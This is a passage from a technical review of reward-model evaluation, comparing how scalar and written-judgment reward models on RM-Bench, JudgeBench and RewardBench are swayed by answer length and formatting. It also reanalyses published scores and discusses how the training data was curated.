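| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 89.5 | 76.7 | 1.67 | 0.48 | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5 | 69.4 | 0.56 | −0.26 | 63.7 | 67.6 |
| Tülu scalar, HH-RLHF data | 69.2 | 49.7 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| Tülu scalar, Stack Exchange data | 86.7 | 23.7 | 0.35 | 1.52 | 58.7 | 60.3 |

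The Skywork model and the smaller RM-R1 model have almost the same overall accuracy, 70.1% and 70.2%. The Skywork model is slightly better at content, but its style pull multiplies the odds in favour of the more elaborate answer by about 3 (e^1.11), compared with 1.6 for RM-R1. Supporters of generative scoring would predict this pattern, since RM-R1 is a written-judgment model. But the two models differ in base model and training data as well as design, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these caused the difference.

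The larger RM-R1 model scores 17 points higher than the smaller one on Hard and has a narrower style gap, at 12.8 points against 19.5. Their style pulls are nearly identical, so on this calculation the whole improvement comes from better judgment of content, although either figure alone could be read as better resistance to style.

The two Tülu models have the same base model and design, and each was trained on 60,000 preference pairs. One was trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other on Stack Exchange. Their content pulls are close, but the Stack Exchange model's style pull is almost four times as large. Changing the source of the labels made a bigger difference to style pull than any other contrast between elaborate-leaning models in the table.

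An average score can improve while the style problem gets worse. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) added extra layers and a more flexible way of combining token states to a scalar model, then compared it with an ordinary version trained on the same data. With the small model Phi-3.5-mini as the base, the changes raised overall RM-Bench accuracy from 58.0% to 59.8% but lowered Hard accuracy from 34.7% to 21.1%. By the same calculation, content pull rose from 0.35 to 0.58 and style pull from 0.98 to 1.89.

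The calculation assumes that style has the same strength in both directions, although being more elaborate may help a correct answer less than it helps a wrong one. It gives one value to three changes of style, although going from concise to Markdown is surely a bigger change than going from detailed to Markdown. It also treats the concise version as having the same content, but a summary leaves things out. Finally, it uses accuracies averaged over four domains in which the pulls differ widely. For example, the Skywork model's style pull is 1.78 in chat and 0.98 in code.

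All six predictions of Normal accuracy are too low, by 1.3 to 3.9 points, possibly because the effect of style varies from pair to pair, which adds noise to the Easy and Hard comparisons but not to the Normal ones. The fit is good enough to distinguish a style pull of 0.5 from one of 1.1, but not to rank two models at 0.47 and 0.48.

### Two ways of averaging

An overall RM-Bench score is meant to be an average over domains, with chat, maths, code and safety each counting for a quarter. Averaging over samples instead counts each prompt equally, which changes the result because the domains differ in size. Ten more points in any domain raise the domain average by 2.5 points. They raise the sample average by 4.0 points if the domain is maths, which supplies 40% of the prompts, but by only 1.0 point if it is chat. Sample averaging therefore favours models that are good at maths, as written-judgment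 models often are.

This has already caused a reporting error. The developers of RewardAnything-8B, a written-judgment model, reported an overall score of 86.4%, but its domain scores (76.7% in chat, 90.3% in maths, 75.2% in code and 90.2% in safety) average 83.1%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, explained the discrepancy by weighting the four scores by the number of prompts in each domain, which gave 86.4%. The difficulty figures had the same problem, and hard accuracy falls from 84.4% to 81.5% when calculated by domain.

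The error was large enough to reverse a ranking. RewardAnything's score of 86.4% is averaged over samples, whereas the published score of the larger RM-R1 model, 83.9%, is averaged over domains. When both scores use the same method, RM-R1 leads. It scores 83.9% to RewardAnything's 83.1% averaged over domains, and would score about 88.2% to 86.4% averaged over samples.

Even scores produced by the same method sometimes differ between papers. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, Chen and colleagues report 78.0% on Easy and 54.9% on Hard, a style gap of 23 points. Miao and colleagues report 89.6% and 50.0% under the same name, a gap of almost 40 points. Neither paper explains the difference. Comparing two models is safer when both were scored in the same evaluation.

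### JudgeBench and the order of the answers

JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, where one answer is objectively right. It controls one surface cue, the order of presentation. A pairwise judge sees each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times. JudgeBench doesn't rewrite answers in different styles, so it can't measure a style gap.

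Wang and colleagues show how much this rule matters. RewardAnything was right on 77.1% of pairs when the correct answer came first and 65.1% when it came second, but only 62.6% in both orders. These figures imply that it judged 14.5% of pairs correctly only when the correct answer came first, 2.5% only when it came second, and 20.4% in neither order. The order of the answers therefore changed the verdict on 17% of pairs, usually in favour of the first answer.

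The rule doesn't lower a pointwise model's accuracy, since order can't affect the scores it gives. A pointwise model that guesses would score 50% on JudgeBench, but a pairwise model that guesses afresh each time would score 25%, and one that always picks the first answer would score zero. The rule therefore affects comparisons between scalar models, which are normally pointwise, and generative models, many of which are pairwise. The lowest-scoring scalar model in the same comparison got 66.9%, above RewardAnything's 62.6%. If JudgeBench had shown each pair once in a random order, RewardAnything's expected score would have been about 71.1%, higher than that scalar model's.

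The strict rule is reasonable for measuring whether a judge can be trusted on a single reading, but it is too harsh for a developer who plans to run both orders and average the results. JudgeBench also averages over samples, unlike RM-Bench, so overall scores on the two benchmarks are calculated differently even when they appear side by side.

In September 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that their model scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, the highest in their comparison on both tests. The JudgeBench score was also the highest on that test's leaderboard on 24 September. Newer models may well have passed both scores since. Wang and colleagues' model avoids the order problem because it reasons in writing about one answer at a time, then judges whether that answer satisfies a stated principle.

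However, the researchers chose the principle separately for each part of each benchmark. For chat in RM-Bench, for example, it was "accuracy of facts", which gives the model the criterion the test uses. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions it was "ethical compliance", an odd choice for reasoning. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the score of the verdict-token version of their model fell from 83.6% to 81.9% on RM-Bench and from 76.3% to 70.9% on JudgeBench. The wording of the prompt can therefore change a score by several points.

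A test of correctness also can't show whether a model judges form sensibly when form matters. Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to test this, using 487 pairs of answers in which human annotators agreed that only one met a criterion such as clarity or avoiding repetition. Their written-judgment model scored 83.8% on it, below all four non-reasoning models they tested. They suspect that models trained to reason about maths and code give too much weight to correctness. Ignoring style completely would be ideal for RM-Bench, but it would prevent a model from marking down repetitive answers.

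### RewardBench and its successor

RewardBench is older than both of these tests and still appears in most papers on reward models. Its four categories are chat, Chat-Hard, safety and reasoning. Chat-Hard contains 456 of the more difficult chat comparisons, and many papers treat a high score on it as a sign that a model judges tricky answers well.

Liu and colleagues criticise RewardBench because, in a typical pair, a strong language model wrote the better answer and a weak one wrote the worse answer. A reward model can then score well by learning to recognise strong models' writing, without finding any error. Some reward models may also have been trained on the test data, and the RewardBench table in *RM-R1* flags the Skywork models for this possible contamination.

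Scores on Chat-Hard can be a poor guide to Hard accuracy on RM-Bench, as these results from Chen and colleagues show:

| Model | Design | Chat-Hard | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 91.0 | 44.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 87.3 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Scalar | 87.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Generative | 80.6 | 64.7 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Written-judgment | 80.3 | 76.7 |

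The two columns rank these five models in opposite orders. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since weak ones tend to do badly on both tests. RM-Bench Hard also covers more than chat, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Skywork model scores 87.3% on Chat-Hard and 33.9% on the chat part of RM-Bench Hard. A high Chat-Hard score is therefore little evidence that a model resists length and Markdown cues. RewardBench as a whole also leaves little room for improvement, since INF-ORM already scores 95.1%.

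RewardBench 2 is a more demanding successor. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, questioned whether even a harder fixed test predicts how reward models handle new material. They compared RewardBench 2's rankings with those from a test built from cases on which reward models disagree. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks, collected answers from a pool of 20 language models, and had ten scalar reward models score the answers. They then rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1 and, for each of the 45 pairs of reward models, selected the ten answer pairs on which the two models disagreed most. If model A scores the first answer 0.6 above the second and model B scores it 0.3 below, the disagreement is 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which answer was better in each of the 450 cases.

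The resulting ranking differed considerably from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, did much worse than on RewardBench 2 and came last, agreeing with Claude in only 24.9% of its cases. This does not mean that it is usually wrong, because the method picks cases where two models disagree. When one agrees with Claude, the other usually doesn't, and the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%.

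It is also unclear whether doing well in this competition shows resistance to surface cues. A Mistral-based scalar model came third, agreeing with Claude 65.3% of the time, but its Hard accuracy in chat on RM-Bench was 12.9%, among the lowest of the models Liu and colleagues tested. Luo and colleagues used a language model rather than people to settle the disagreements. If that judge also favours longer and more heavily formatted answers, a reward model with the same bias would score higher in the competition.

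## Do written judgments resist style better when the training data are the same?

Published rankings of reward models can't isolate the effect of written judgments, because the models differ in almost everything else too. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 85.9% on RM-Bench for a 14-billion-parameter model that writes its judgment in two rounds, 15 points above the best scalar model in their table, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, at 70.9%. But the scalar model is five times larger and starts from a different base model, and the written-judgment model trained partly on special collections of maths and code pairs and on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. A scalar model trained on HelpSteer3 had already scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, and the written-judgment model leads that one by only 3.5 points.

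A fair test would train scalar and generative reward models on the same preference pairs, starting from the same base model. Three sets of experiments come close, but each falls short in a different way.

### How NVIDIA trained the HelpSteer3 models

The dataset behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* has about 40,000 pairs of answers. Three to five people judged each pair and recorded how strongly they preferred one answer. About 8,000 of the pairs are in languages other than English, and the rest cover general requests, science and code. The researchers trained both scalar and generative reward models on all the pairs, on the English ones alone, on the multilingual ones alone, and on an older dataset called HelpSteer2-Preference.

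The scalar models were trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in one pass over the data, using a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that gives more weight to strong preferences.

The written-judgment models started from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, a smaller relative of the same Llama model with extra training in reasoning. Each model reads the conversation and both answers, writes an analysis of each answer, and then produces three numbers: a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer, and a ranking from 1 (the first is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). Reinforcement learning then penalises the distance from the annotators' numbers:

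R = −|P₁ − G₁| − |P₂ − G₂| − |P_r − G_r|,

where P₁, P₂ and P_r are the model's two helpfulness scores and its ranking, and G₁, G₂ and G_r are the annotators'. If the annotators gave the answers 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the model produces 5, 2 and 1, the reward is −1 − 0 − 1 = −2. A badly formatted reply loses another 100 points. The analysis itself earns nothing, except through the numbers that follow it.

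Both designs were trained on the same pairs, but the written-judgment models, unlike the scalar models, were also trained on helpfulness scores for single answers. Their prompt included instructions to consider accuracy and to check that an answer was detailed without being too wordy. Their training also made two to four passes through the data. Any of these differences could make a model more resistant to style, even if the written analysis did not help.

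### Gains in maths and code, but not in chat

The table gives RM-Bench accuracy by domain and the overall JudgeBench score, both in per cent. Each cell gives the scalar model's score first and the written-judgment model's second.

| Training data | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All HelpSteer3 | 73.6 / 73.7 | 82.7 / 91.4 | 66.1 / 75.0 | 91.4 / 90.6 | 78.5 / 82.7 | 68.9 / 75.1 |
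| English | 75.4 / 73.6 | 84.5 / 92.7 | 69.3 / 74.7 | 90.4 / 90.4 | 79.9 / 82.8 | 73.7 / 73.4 |
| Multilingual | 86.2 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 91.9 | 66.8 / 74.7 | 94.1 / 92.9 | 82.4 / 84.2 | 69.4 / 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.6 / 69.9 | 74.1 / 91.2 | 63.7 / 73.9 | 93.8 / 92.0 | 77.3 / 81.7 | 68.6 / 72.0 |

The written-judgment model scores higher overall on RM-Bench for all four datasets, by 1.8 to 4.4 points. The lead comes entirely from maths, where it gains 8 to 17 points, and code, where it gains 5 to 10. In safety it is level or slightly behind. In chat it is level on one dataset, slightly behind on another, and 8 to 9 points behind on the other two.

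A model whose main advantage was resistance to style would show a different pattern. RM-Bench's style cue is strongest in chat. A weaker response to style should raise the chat score, because Hard accuracy would rise by more than Easy accuracy fell. The 2024 Skywork model, for example, has a chat style pull of 1.78. By the same rough calculation that gave that figure, halving the pull would raise its chat accuracy by about 5 points, even if its judgment of content did not improve.

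The maths scores suggest a different explanation for the gains. The scalar models score between 74.1% and 84.5% on maths depending on the data, while the written-judgment models all score between 91.2% and 92.7%. The written-judgment models' ability to judge maths doesn't seem to come from the preference pairs. It most likely comes from the base model, which could already work through a maths problem before NVIDIA trained it to judge.

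The base model could also explain some of the loss in chat. The wrong answers there contain planted factual errors, and a model with 49 billion parameters may store fewer facts than one with 70 billion.

### The published Hard scores use two kinds of average

RM-Bench's split into Easy, Normal and Hard should show the effect of style more directly. Going by the scores in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, written judgments bring almost no benefit on Hard comparisons. When trained on all the data, the scalar model scores 71.9% and the written-judgment model 71.2%. Their scores are 71.1% and 72.1% when trained on the English data, and 80.0% and 75.1% when trained on the multilingual data.

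These scores aren't comparable. Easy, Normal and Hard each cover three of the nine cells in RM-Bench's matrix, so their mean should equal the overall score if the researchers averaged everything the same way. For the written-judgment model trained on all the data, the three columns and the four domains both average 82.7%. For the scalar model, the three columns average 81.9%, but the overall score is 78.5%. Weighting its domain scores by their number of prompts gives 81.9%. The English and multilingual models show the same mismatch. The scalar models' difficulty scores therefore count every prompt equally, while the written-judgment models' scores count every domain equally. Counting every prompt equally favours the scalar models, because maths and safety supply almost three quarters of the prompts, and these models do better there than in code.

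*RLBFF* also reports results for two of the three scalar models, with difficulty scores that do average to the overall figure. It puts Hard accuracy at 64.2% rather than 71.9% for the model trained on all the data, and at 63.5% rather than 71.1% for the English one.

*RLBFF* has no such row for the multilingual model, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives accuracies for enough cells of the matrix to calculate that model's Hard score. For the English scalar model, the three Hard cells are 59.8%, 54.9% and 75.8%. Their average is 63.5%, exactly the corrected score, so the cells must count domains equally. For the multilingual scalar model, the same three cells are 78.3%, 76.7% and 79.8%, which average 78.3%.

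Its Easy and Normal scores must add up to about 168.9 for the overall score to be 82.4%. Two of the three Normal cells are 84.7% and 83.8%. Assuming the third is similar, Normal is about 84.3% and Easy about 84.6%.

| Training data | Design | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All HelpSteer3 | Scalar | 89.2 | 82.0 | 64.2 | 25.0 |
| | Written-judgment | 91.2 | 85.7 | 71.2 | 20.0 |
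| English | Scalar | 92.1 | 84.1 | 63.5 | 28.6 |
| | Written-judgment | 90.5 | 85.9 | 72.1 | 18.4 |
| Multilingual | Scalar | about 84.6 | about 84.3 | 78.3 | about 6 |
| | Written-judgment | 90.7 | 86.7 | 75.1 | 15.6 |

With the averages put right, written judgments raise Hard accuracy by 7.0 points on all the data and by 8.6 points on the English data. On the multilingual data they lower it by 3.2 points, and the scalar model has much the smaller style gap. So the answer depends on the training data, even within one paper by one team. (Why multilingual pairs should make a scalar model so much less sensitive to style is a question about data, which the next section takes up.)

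### What happens on the same base model

NVIDIA's failed attempt to build a written-judgment model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is the only case in the paper where both designs share a base model as well as a dataset. After training on all the HelpSteer3 pairs, the written-judgment model scored 72.5% on RM-Bench against the scalar model's 78.5%, and 53.4% on JudgeBench against 68.9%.

| Base model | Scalar | Written-judgment |
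|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1 | not reported | 82.7 |

Changing the base model added 10.2 points to the written-judgment model, more than twice its final lead over the scalar model. The comparison doesn't include a scalar head on the reasoning model. That model might score about the same as a scalar head on the ordinary chat model, since it can't write anything out before scoring, or it might score higher if the reasoning training improved the hidden states. Without that result, it is unclear how much of the 4.2-point lead comes from the written judgment and how much from the better base.

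The new base model raised scores by 20.6 points in maths, 14.0 in code and 7.0 in chat, while the safety score fell slightly. The style gap also shrank, from 26.3 to 20.0 points, but gaps tend to shrink when a model gets better at judging content.

### The "scalar" model in RLBFF gives a verdict token

*RLBFF* seems at first to offer a cleaner comparison, because Wang and colleagues trained what they call a scalar model and a generative model on the same new labels.

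However, their scalar model is a verdict-token model with no separate scoring head. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether an answer satisfies a stated principle, and the score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The generative model uses the same score but reasons in writing first. Comparing the two shows what the writing adds, although here too the base models differ, since the generative model starts from Qwen3-32B.

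The labels came from feedback that HelpSteer3's annotators had written about each answer. A language model turned the feedback into principles such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", each with a yes or a no and a supporting quotation. The researchers kept a principle only if it had a close match in the feedback of every other annotator for that answer. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging the matches. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority view agreed with the extracted label 88.9% of the time.

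Wang and colleagues also trained a verdict-token model on a single question, whether the answer was helpful. That gives a series of four models with increasingly elaborate training:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap | Overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, preference pairs | 89.2 | 82.0 | 64.2 | 25.0 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Verdict-token, helpfulness only | 85.3 | 82.3 | 72.2 | 13.1 | 79.9 | 71.4 |
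| Verdict-token, many principles | 85.5 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 5.0 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Written-judgment, many principles | 88.9 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 5.5 | 86.2 | 81.4 |

The first three models start from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and draw on the same prompts and answers. None of them writes any reasoning, yet the style gap falls from 25.0 points to 5.0 across the three. The written-judgment model is more accurate in every column, but its style gap is no smaller.

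The labels changed along with the verdict token, so the fall can't be attributed to the token. Unlike a preference pair, an accuracy label refers only to accuracy, and the prompt at test time also names the criterion that RM-Bench tests. The same labels helped less with a smaller base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, narrowing the style gap from 26.3 to 16.5 points.

Adding the written reasoning changed the scores in each domain in the same way as in the HelpSteer3 experiments. Maths rose by 10.1 points and code by 6.6, while chat fell by 4.9 and safety by 1.4. On JudgeBench, the reasoning questions improved by 11.2 points and coding by 9.5, but the knowledge questions improved by only 0.6, since writing out the steps can help a model work through a proof but not recall a fact it never learned.

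### Strong on RM-Bench, weak on JudgeBench

Wang and colleagues noticed that several written-judgment models with high RM-Bench scores fall below scalar models on JudgeBench:

| Model | Design | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3-Qwen3-14B | Written-judgment | 84.9 | 60.9 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Written-judgment | 83.9 | 66.0 |
| RewardAnything-8B | Written-judgment | 83.1 | 62.6 |
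| Scalar model trained on all HelpSteer3 | Scalar | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Scalar | 70.7 | 66.9 |

The researchers attribute the reversal to JudgeBench's rule that a pairwise model must be right in both orders.

Order is probably not the only cause. On the knowledge questions, the three written-judgment models score between 50.0% and 61.0%, and the two scalar models score 62.3% and 63.0%. The scalar models have 70 billion parameters and the others between 8 and 32 billion, so the scalar models may also contain more factual knowledge. RM-R1 beats both scalar models on maths and coding even under the strict rule, scoring 85.7% on maths and 73.8% on coding. These are again leaderboard comparisons, so they can't show how writing a judgment affects a given model. They do show that a high RM-Bench score doesn't guarantee resistance to every surface cue, since a model can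 be little affected by Markdown and still favour whichever answer comes first.

### Short critiques and long reasoning from one 8B model

In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) matched the base model and data most closely. They trained every model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference.

To teach the model to reason, they had a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judge each pair ten times. They dropped the pairs on which it never agreed with the human label, leaving about 6,000. For each of these, they kept the longest reasoning that reached the right verdict. The 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate this reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The imitation step may explain why the method worked on an ordinary chat model when NVIDIA's did not, since NVIDIA describes no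 such step before its reinforcement learning.

Hong and colleagues compared the result with a Bradley–Terry scalar model and with two models that write short critiques. One of these learned from the annotators' own written reasons, and the other from summaries that QwQ-32B wrote after it had finished reasoning. RM-Bench accuracy is in per cent, and length is the average number of tokens the model writes per judgment:

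| Model | Length | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Domain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | none | 61.1 | 59.5 | 53.9 | 88.3 | 65.7 |
| Short critique, from human reasons | 102 | 60.9 | 59.3 | 51.9 | 88.2 | 65.1 |
| Short critique, from QwQ summaries | 401 | 59.4 | 58.3 | 52.1 | 88.9 | 64.7 |
| Long reasoning | 1,799 | 66.4 | 72.3 | 54.7 | 91.5 | 71.2 |

(The published averages count each prompt equally, which puts the scalar model at 68.3% and the long-reasoning model at 75.1%. The domain averages here are recalculated to match the other tables.)

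The short critiques brought no improvement over the scalar model. Taking the majority verdict of 16 short critiques didn't help much either, even though, when the critiques followed QwQ's summaries, it used more than three times as many tokens as one long piece of reasoning. So a written reason isn't enough by itself, and the model also seems to need room to check its work and revise its verdict. In a separate test, training on the longest reasoning for each pair gave better results than training on the shortest.

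Learning from a stronger model can't alone explain the gain. That model, QwQ, wrote both the long reasoning and the summaries, but the model trained on the summaries did no better than the scalar one. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the long reasoning may still have picked up some of QwQ's ability, along with its habit of writing at length.

Most of the improvement is again in maths, which rises by 12.8 points, while code barely changes. Chat rises by 5.3 points, which supports the idea that chat scores fell in the NVIDIA experiments because the base models were smaller. In a second version, where the models also predicted how strong each preference was, long reasoning scored 9.6 points higher than the scalar model in maths and 2.1 higher in chat, but 4.5 lower in code.

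The chat gain could come from ignoring Markdown or from spotting the planted errors. Hong and colleagues report RM-Bench scores by domain, but not the Easy, Normal and Hard scores that could separate the two explanations.

The long-reasoning model had a small advantage on ordinary human preferences. It agreed with the annotators on 73.3% of HelpSteer3 pairs, compared with 71.9% for the scalar model.

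### How much of the gain is resistance to style?

The rough calculation applied earlier to RM-Bench scores divides a model's preferences into a content pull, towards the correct answer, and a style pull, towards the more elaborate one. Applied to the matched comparisons that have Easy and Hard scores, it gives:

| Comparison | Content pull, before | Content pull, after | Style pull, before | Style pull, after |
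|---|---|---|---|---|
| All HelpSteer3, scalar to written-judgment | 1.35 | 1.62 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| English, scalar to written-judgment | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Multilingual, scalar to written-judgment | about 1.49 | 1.69 | about 0.21 | 0.59 |
| RLBFF, verdict-token to written-judgment | 1.60 | 1.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Content pull rises in all four rows. Style pull falls clearly in one row, rises clearly in another, and hardly changes in the other two. Normal accuracy, which isn't used in the calculation, also rises in every row, by between 1.5 and 3.7 points, which supports the finding that content pull rises.

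For the models trained on all the HelpSteer3 data, about 6 of the 7 points gained on Hard come from better judgment of content and about 1 from resistance to style. For the English models the proportions are nearly reversed, with about 2 points from content and 6 from style. In *RLBFF*, the whole 2.9-point gain comes from content. On the multilingual data, the written-judgment model is better at content but loses more through its greater attention to style. (The scalar model's style pull there rests on an estimated Easy score, but any plausible value leaves it below 0.3.)

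Even in English, the written-judgment model's lower sensitivity to style may come partly from its ability to check content. It did slightly worse than the scalar model in chat, where style is the strongest cue, so the lower sensitivity probably comes mostly from maths and code, where a model that can work out the answer can rely less on style. That benefit would disappear on questions where working through the problem doesn't settle which answer is right.

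The failed NVIDIA model fits this account. Written judgments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a content pull of 0.98 and a style pull of 0.67. Moving to the reasoning model raised the content pull to 1.62 but barely changed the style pull, which was 0.72, so better reasoning made the judge more accurate without reducing its bias toward elaborate answers.

Averaging more judgments doesn't weaken the attraction to style either. When the HelpSteer3 researchers averaged 32 judgments from each model, overall accuracy rose by 1.3 points on all three selections of HelpSteer3 data. The style gaps went from 20.0 to 20.3 points, from 18.4 to 18.3, and from 15.6 to 16.2. Averaging cancels errors that vary between judgments, but not a preference for long answers that all 32 share.

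Written judgments may still make style pull less dependent on the choice of data. Across the three selections of HelpSteer3 pairs, style pull ranges from about 0.21 to 0.95 for the scalar models, but only from 0.59 to 0.72 for the written-judgment models. Written judgments could therefore be a useful safeguard for a developer with badly skewed pairs. With the multilingual pairs, though, the scalar model resisted style better.

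## Can a scalar model become as robust through better data or correction?

A scalar model trained on HelpSteer3's multilingual pairs showed little preference for elaborate answers, so a strong preference for them can't be inherent to a linear head. Developers who want to keep the scalar design can change the preference data before training or correct the finished model's scores.

### What separates HelpSteer3's English and multilingual models

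NVIDIA trained both scalar models from the same Llama model with the same loss, so the preference pairs are the main difference between them. On RM-Bench, the two models are nearly equally accurate when both answers are concise, at 84.6% for the English model and 84.7% for the multilingual one. When only the wrong answer is detailed, accuracy falls by 24.8 points for the English model but only 6.4 for the multilingual one. Adding Markdown to the wrong answer when both are detailed has a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 7.5 points for the English model and 4.0 for the multilingual one.

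*HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes the difference to the labels. In the multilingual subset, preferred answers are on average only 3.6% longer than rejected ones, compared with 8.7% to 19.4% in the English subsets. NVIDIA also trained a scalar model on each English subset separately. The scores below count every prompt equally, and the last column applies the earlier rough calculation of style pull.

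| Training subset | Pairs | Preferred answers longer by | Easy | Hard | Style gap | Style pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 3.6% | 86.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 | 0.24 |
| General | 18,638 | 8.7% | 90.4 | 67.5 | 22.9 | 0.76 |
| Science | 4,918 | 10.6% | 90.6 | 70.1 | 20.5 | 0.71 |
| Code | 8,857 | 19.4% | 94.0 | 52.2 | 41.8 | 1.33 |

The order is almost what the length explanation predicts. The table also weakens two other explanations, subset size and prompt source. The code and multilingual subsets are about the same size and both take their prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, yet they produce the largest and smallest style gaps. NVIDIA had asked the code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, so some of the code-trained model's tendency to score elaborate answers higher comes from those instructions.

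Other differences are harder to rule out. The multilingual annotators came from a separate company, Translated, and expressed milder preferences than the Scale AI annotators who judged the English pairs. The loss gives less weight to mild preferences, so the multilingual pairs may have had less effect on the model. A length bias learned from Chinese or Korean answers may also carry over only partly to an English benchmark.

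The account explains the Markdown results less well. Preferred answers in the multilingual subset have 263% more headings than rejected ones and 77% more bold text. Both differences are larger than in any English subset, yet the model trained on these pairs responds less to Markdown than the English model does. Headings are rare in the data (about one in every three preferred answers), which may limit what the model learns from them, but the paper doesn't test this.

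### How the Skywork team curated 26 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of data more broadly by training a scalar model on each of 39 public preference datasets with the same recipe. RM-Bench accuracy ranged from 51.6% to 73.5%. Models trained on the two sets of Chatbot Arena votes scored 55.6% and 58.4%, among the lowest, although they were the best at predicting other Arena votes. So a model can learn what visitors to a chatbot site prefer and still be poor at choosing the correct answer when the wrong one has the more appealing style. A model trained on all the datasets merged averaged 68.9% over seven benchmarks, slightly below the best model trained on a single dataset.

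The team's remedy was to check and relabel public pairs in two stages. In Stage 1, language models recorded each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need, and wrote a guideline for judging the pair. Human annotators then verified some of the pairs. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have code executed, and they could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves. The verified pairs formed a trusted "gold" set.

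For the rest of Stage 1, the team repeated the same loop eight times. They trained a Bradley–Terry model, tested it on the gold pairs, and searched the unverified pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong or ordered correctly with low confidence. If the model gave the correct order a probability p of 0.5 or less, they fetched eight similar pairs. Otherwise they fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which meant four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team combined their votes. This stage produced about a million pairs.

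Stage 2 used no new human labels. The best model from Stage 1 checked tens of millions of remaining pairs, and language models rechecked those where its prediction differed from the original label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, served as another check. The filter kept about 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. The team also trained an experimental model on the 26 million kept pairs and on pairs from the discarded pool with their labels reversed. They called it the 40M model, after the 40 million pairs in the full collection. People who judged samples agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those that it reversed.

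Human guidance accounts for much of the benefit. In an early version of the pipeline, after eight rounds, the original pairs gave an average benchmark score of 72.2%. Filtering and reversing labels with human guidance raised this to 83.0%, while the same steps guided only by language models and a reward model raised it to 74.5%. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

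These steps make labels more accurate but don't balance length or formatting directly. More accurate labels should weaken any cue that predicted the label only because annotators were careless. The researchers saw the reverse effect in early experiments, which they describe as under-studied. When they mixed pairs expressing opposite preferences, models tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. A plausible explanation is that opposing labels about content cancel out, leaving form as the only consistent signal.

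### From 46.6% to 93.5% on Hard

The 40M model scores 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard, a style gap of 4.1 points. The model trained on the 26 million curated pairs alone scores 86.5% on Hard. Both have 8 billion parameters and write nothing before scoring, yet they beat the much larger written-judgment model in *RLBFF*, which scores 83.4% on Hard. The first-generation Skywork model, also an 8-billion-parameter scalar model built on Llama 3.1, scored 46.6% on Hard.

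But the same 26 million pairs gave a far lower Hard score, 70.1%, when the base model was Qwen3-8B. The authors observe that the gap between difficulty levels shrinks as models get larger, which can't explain a 16-point difference between two 8-billion-parameter models. Dividing the scores into content pull and style pull offers a better clue:

| Scalar model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content pull | Style pull |
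|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| V2, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 1.56 | 0.82 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.64 | 0.79 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 2.67 | 0.81 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B, 40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 3.19 | 0.52 |

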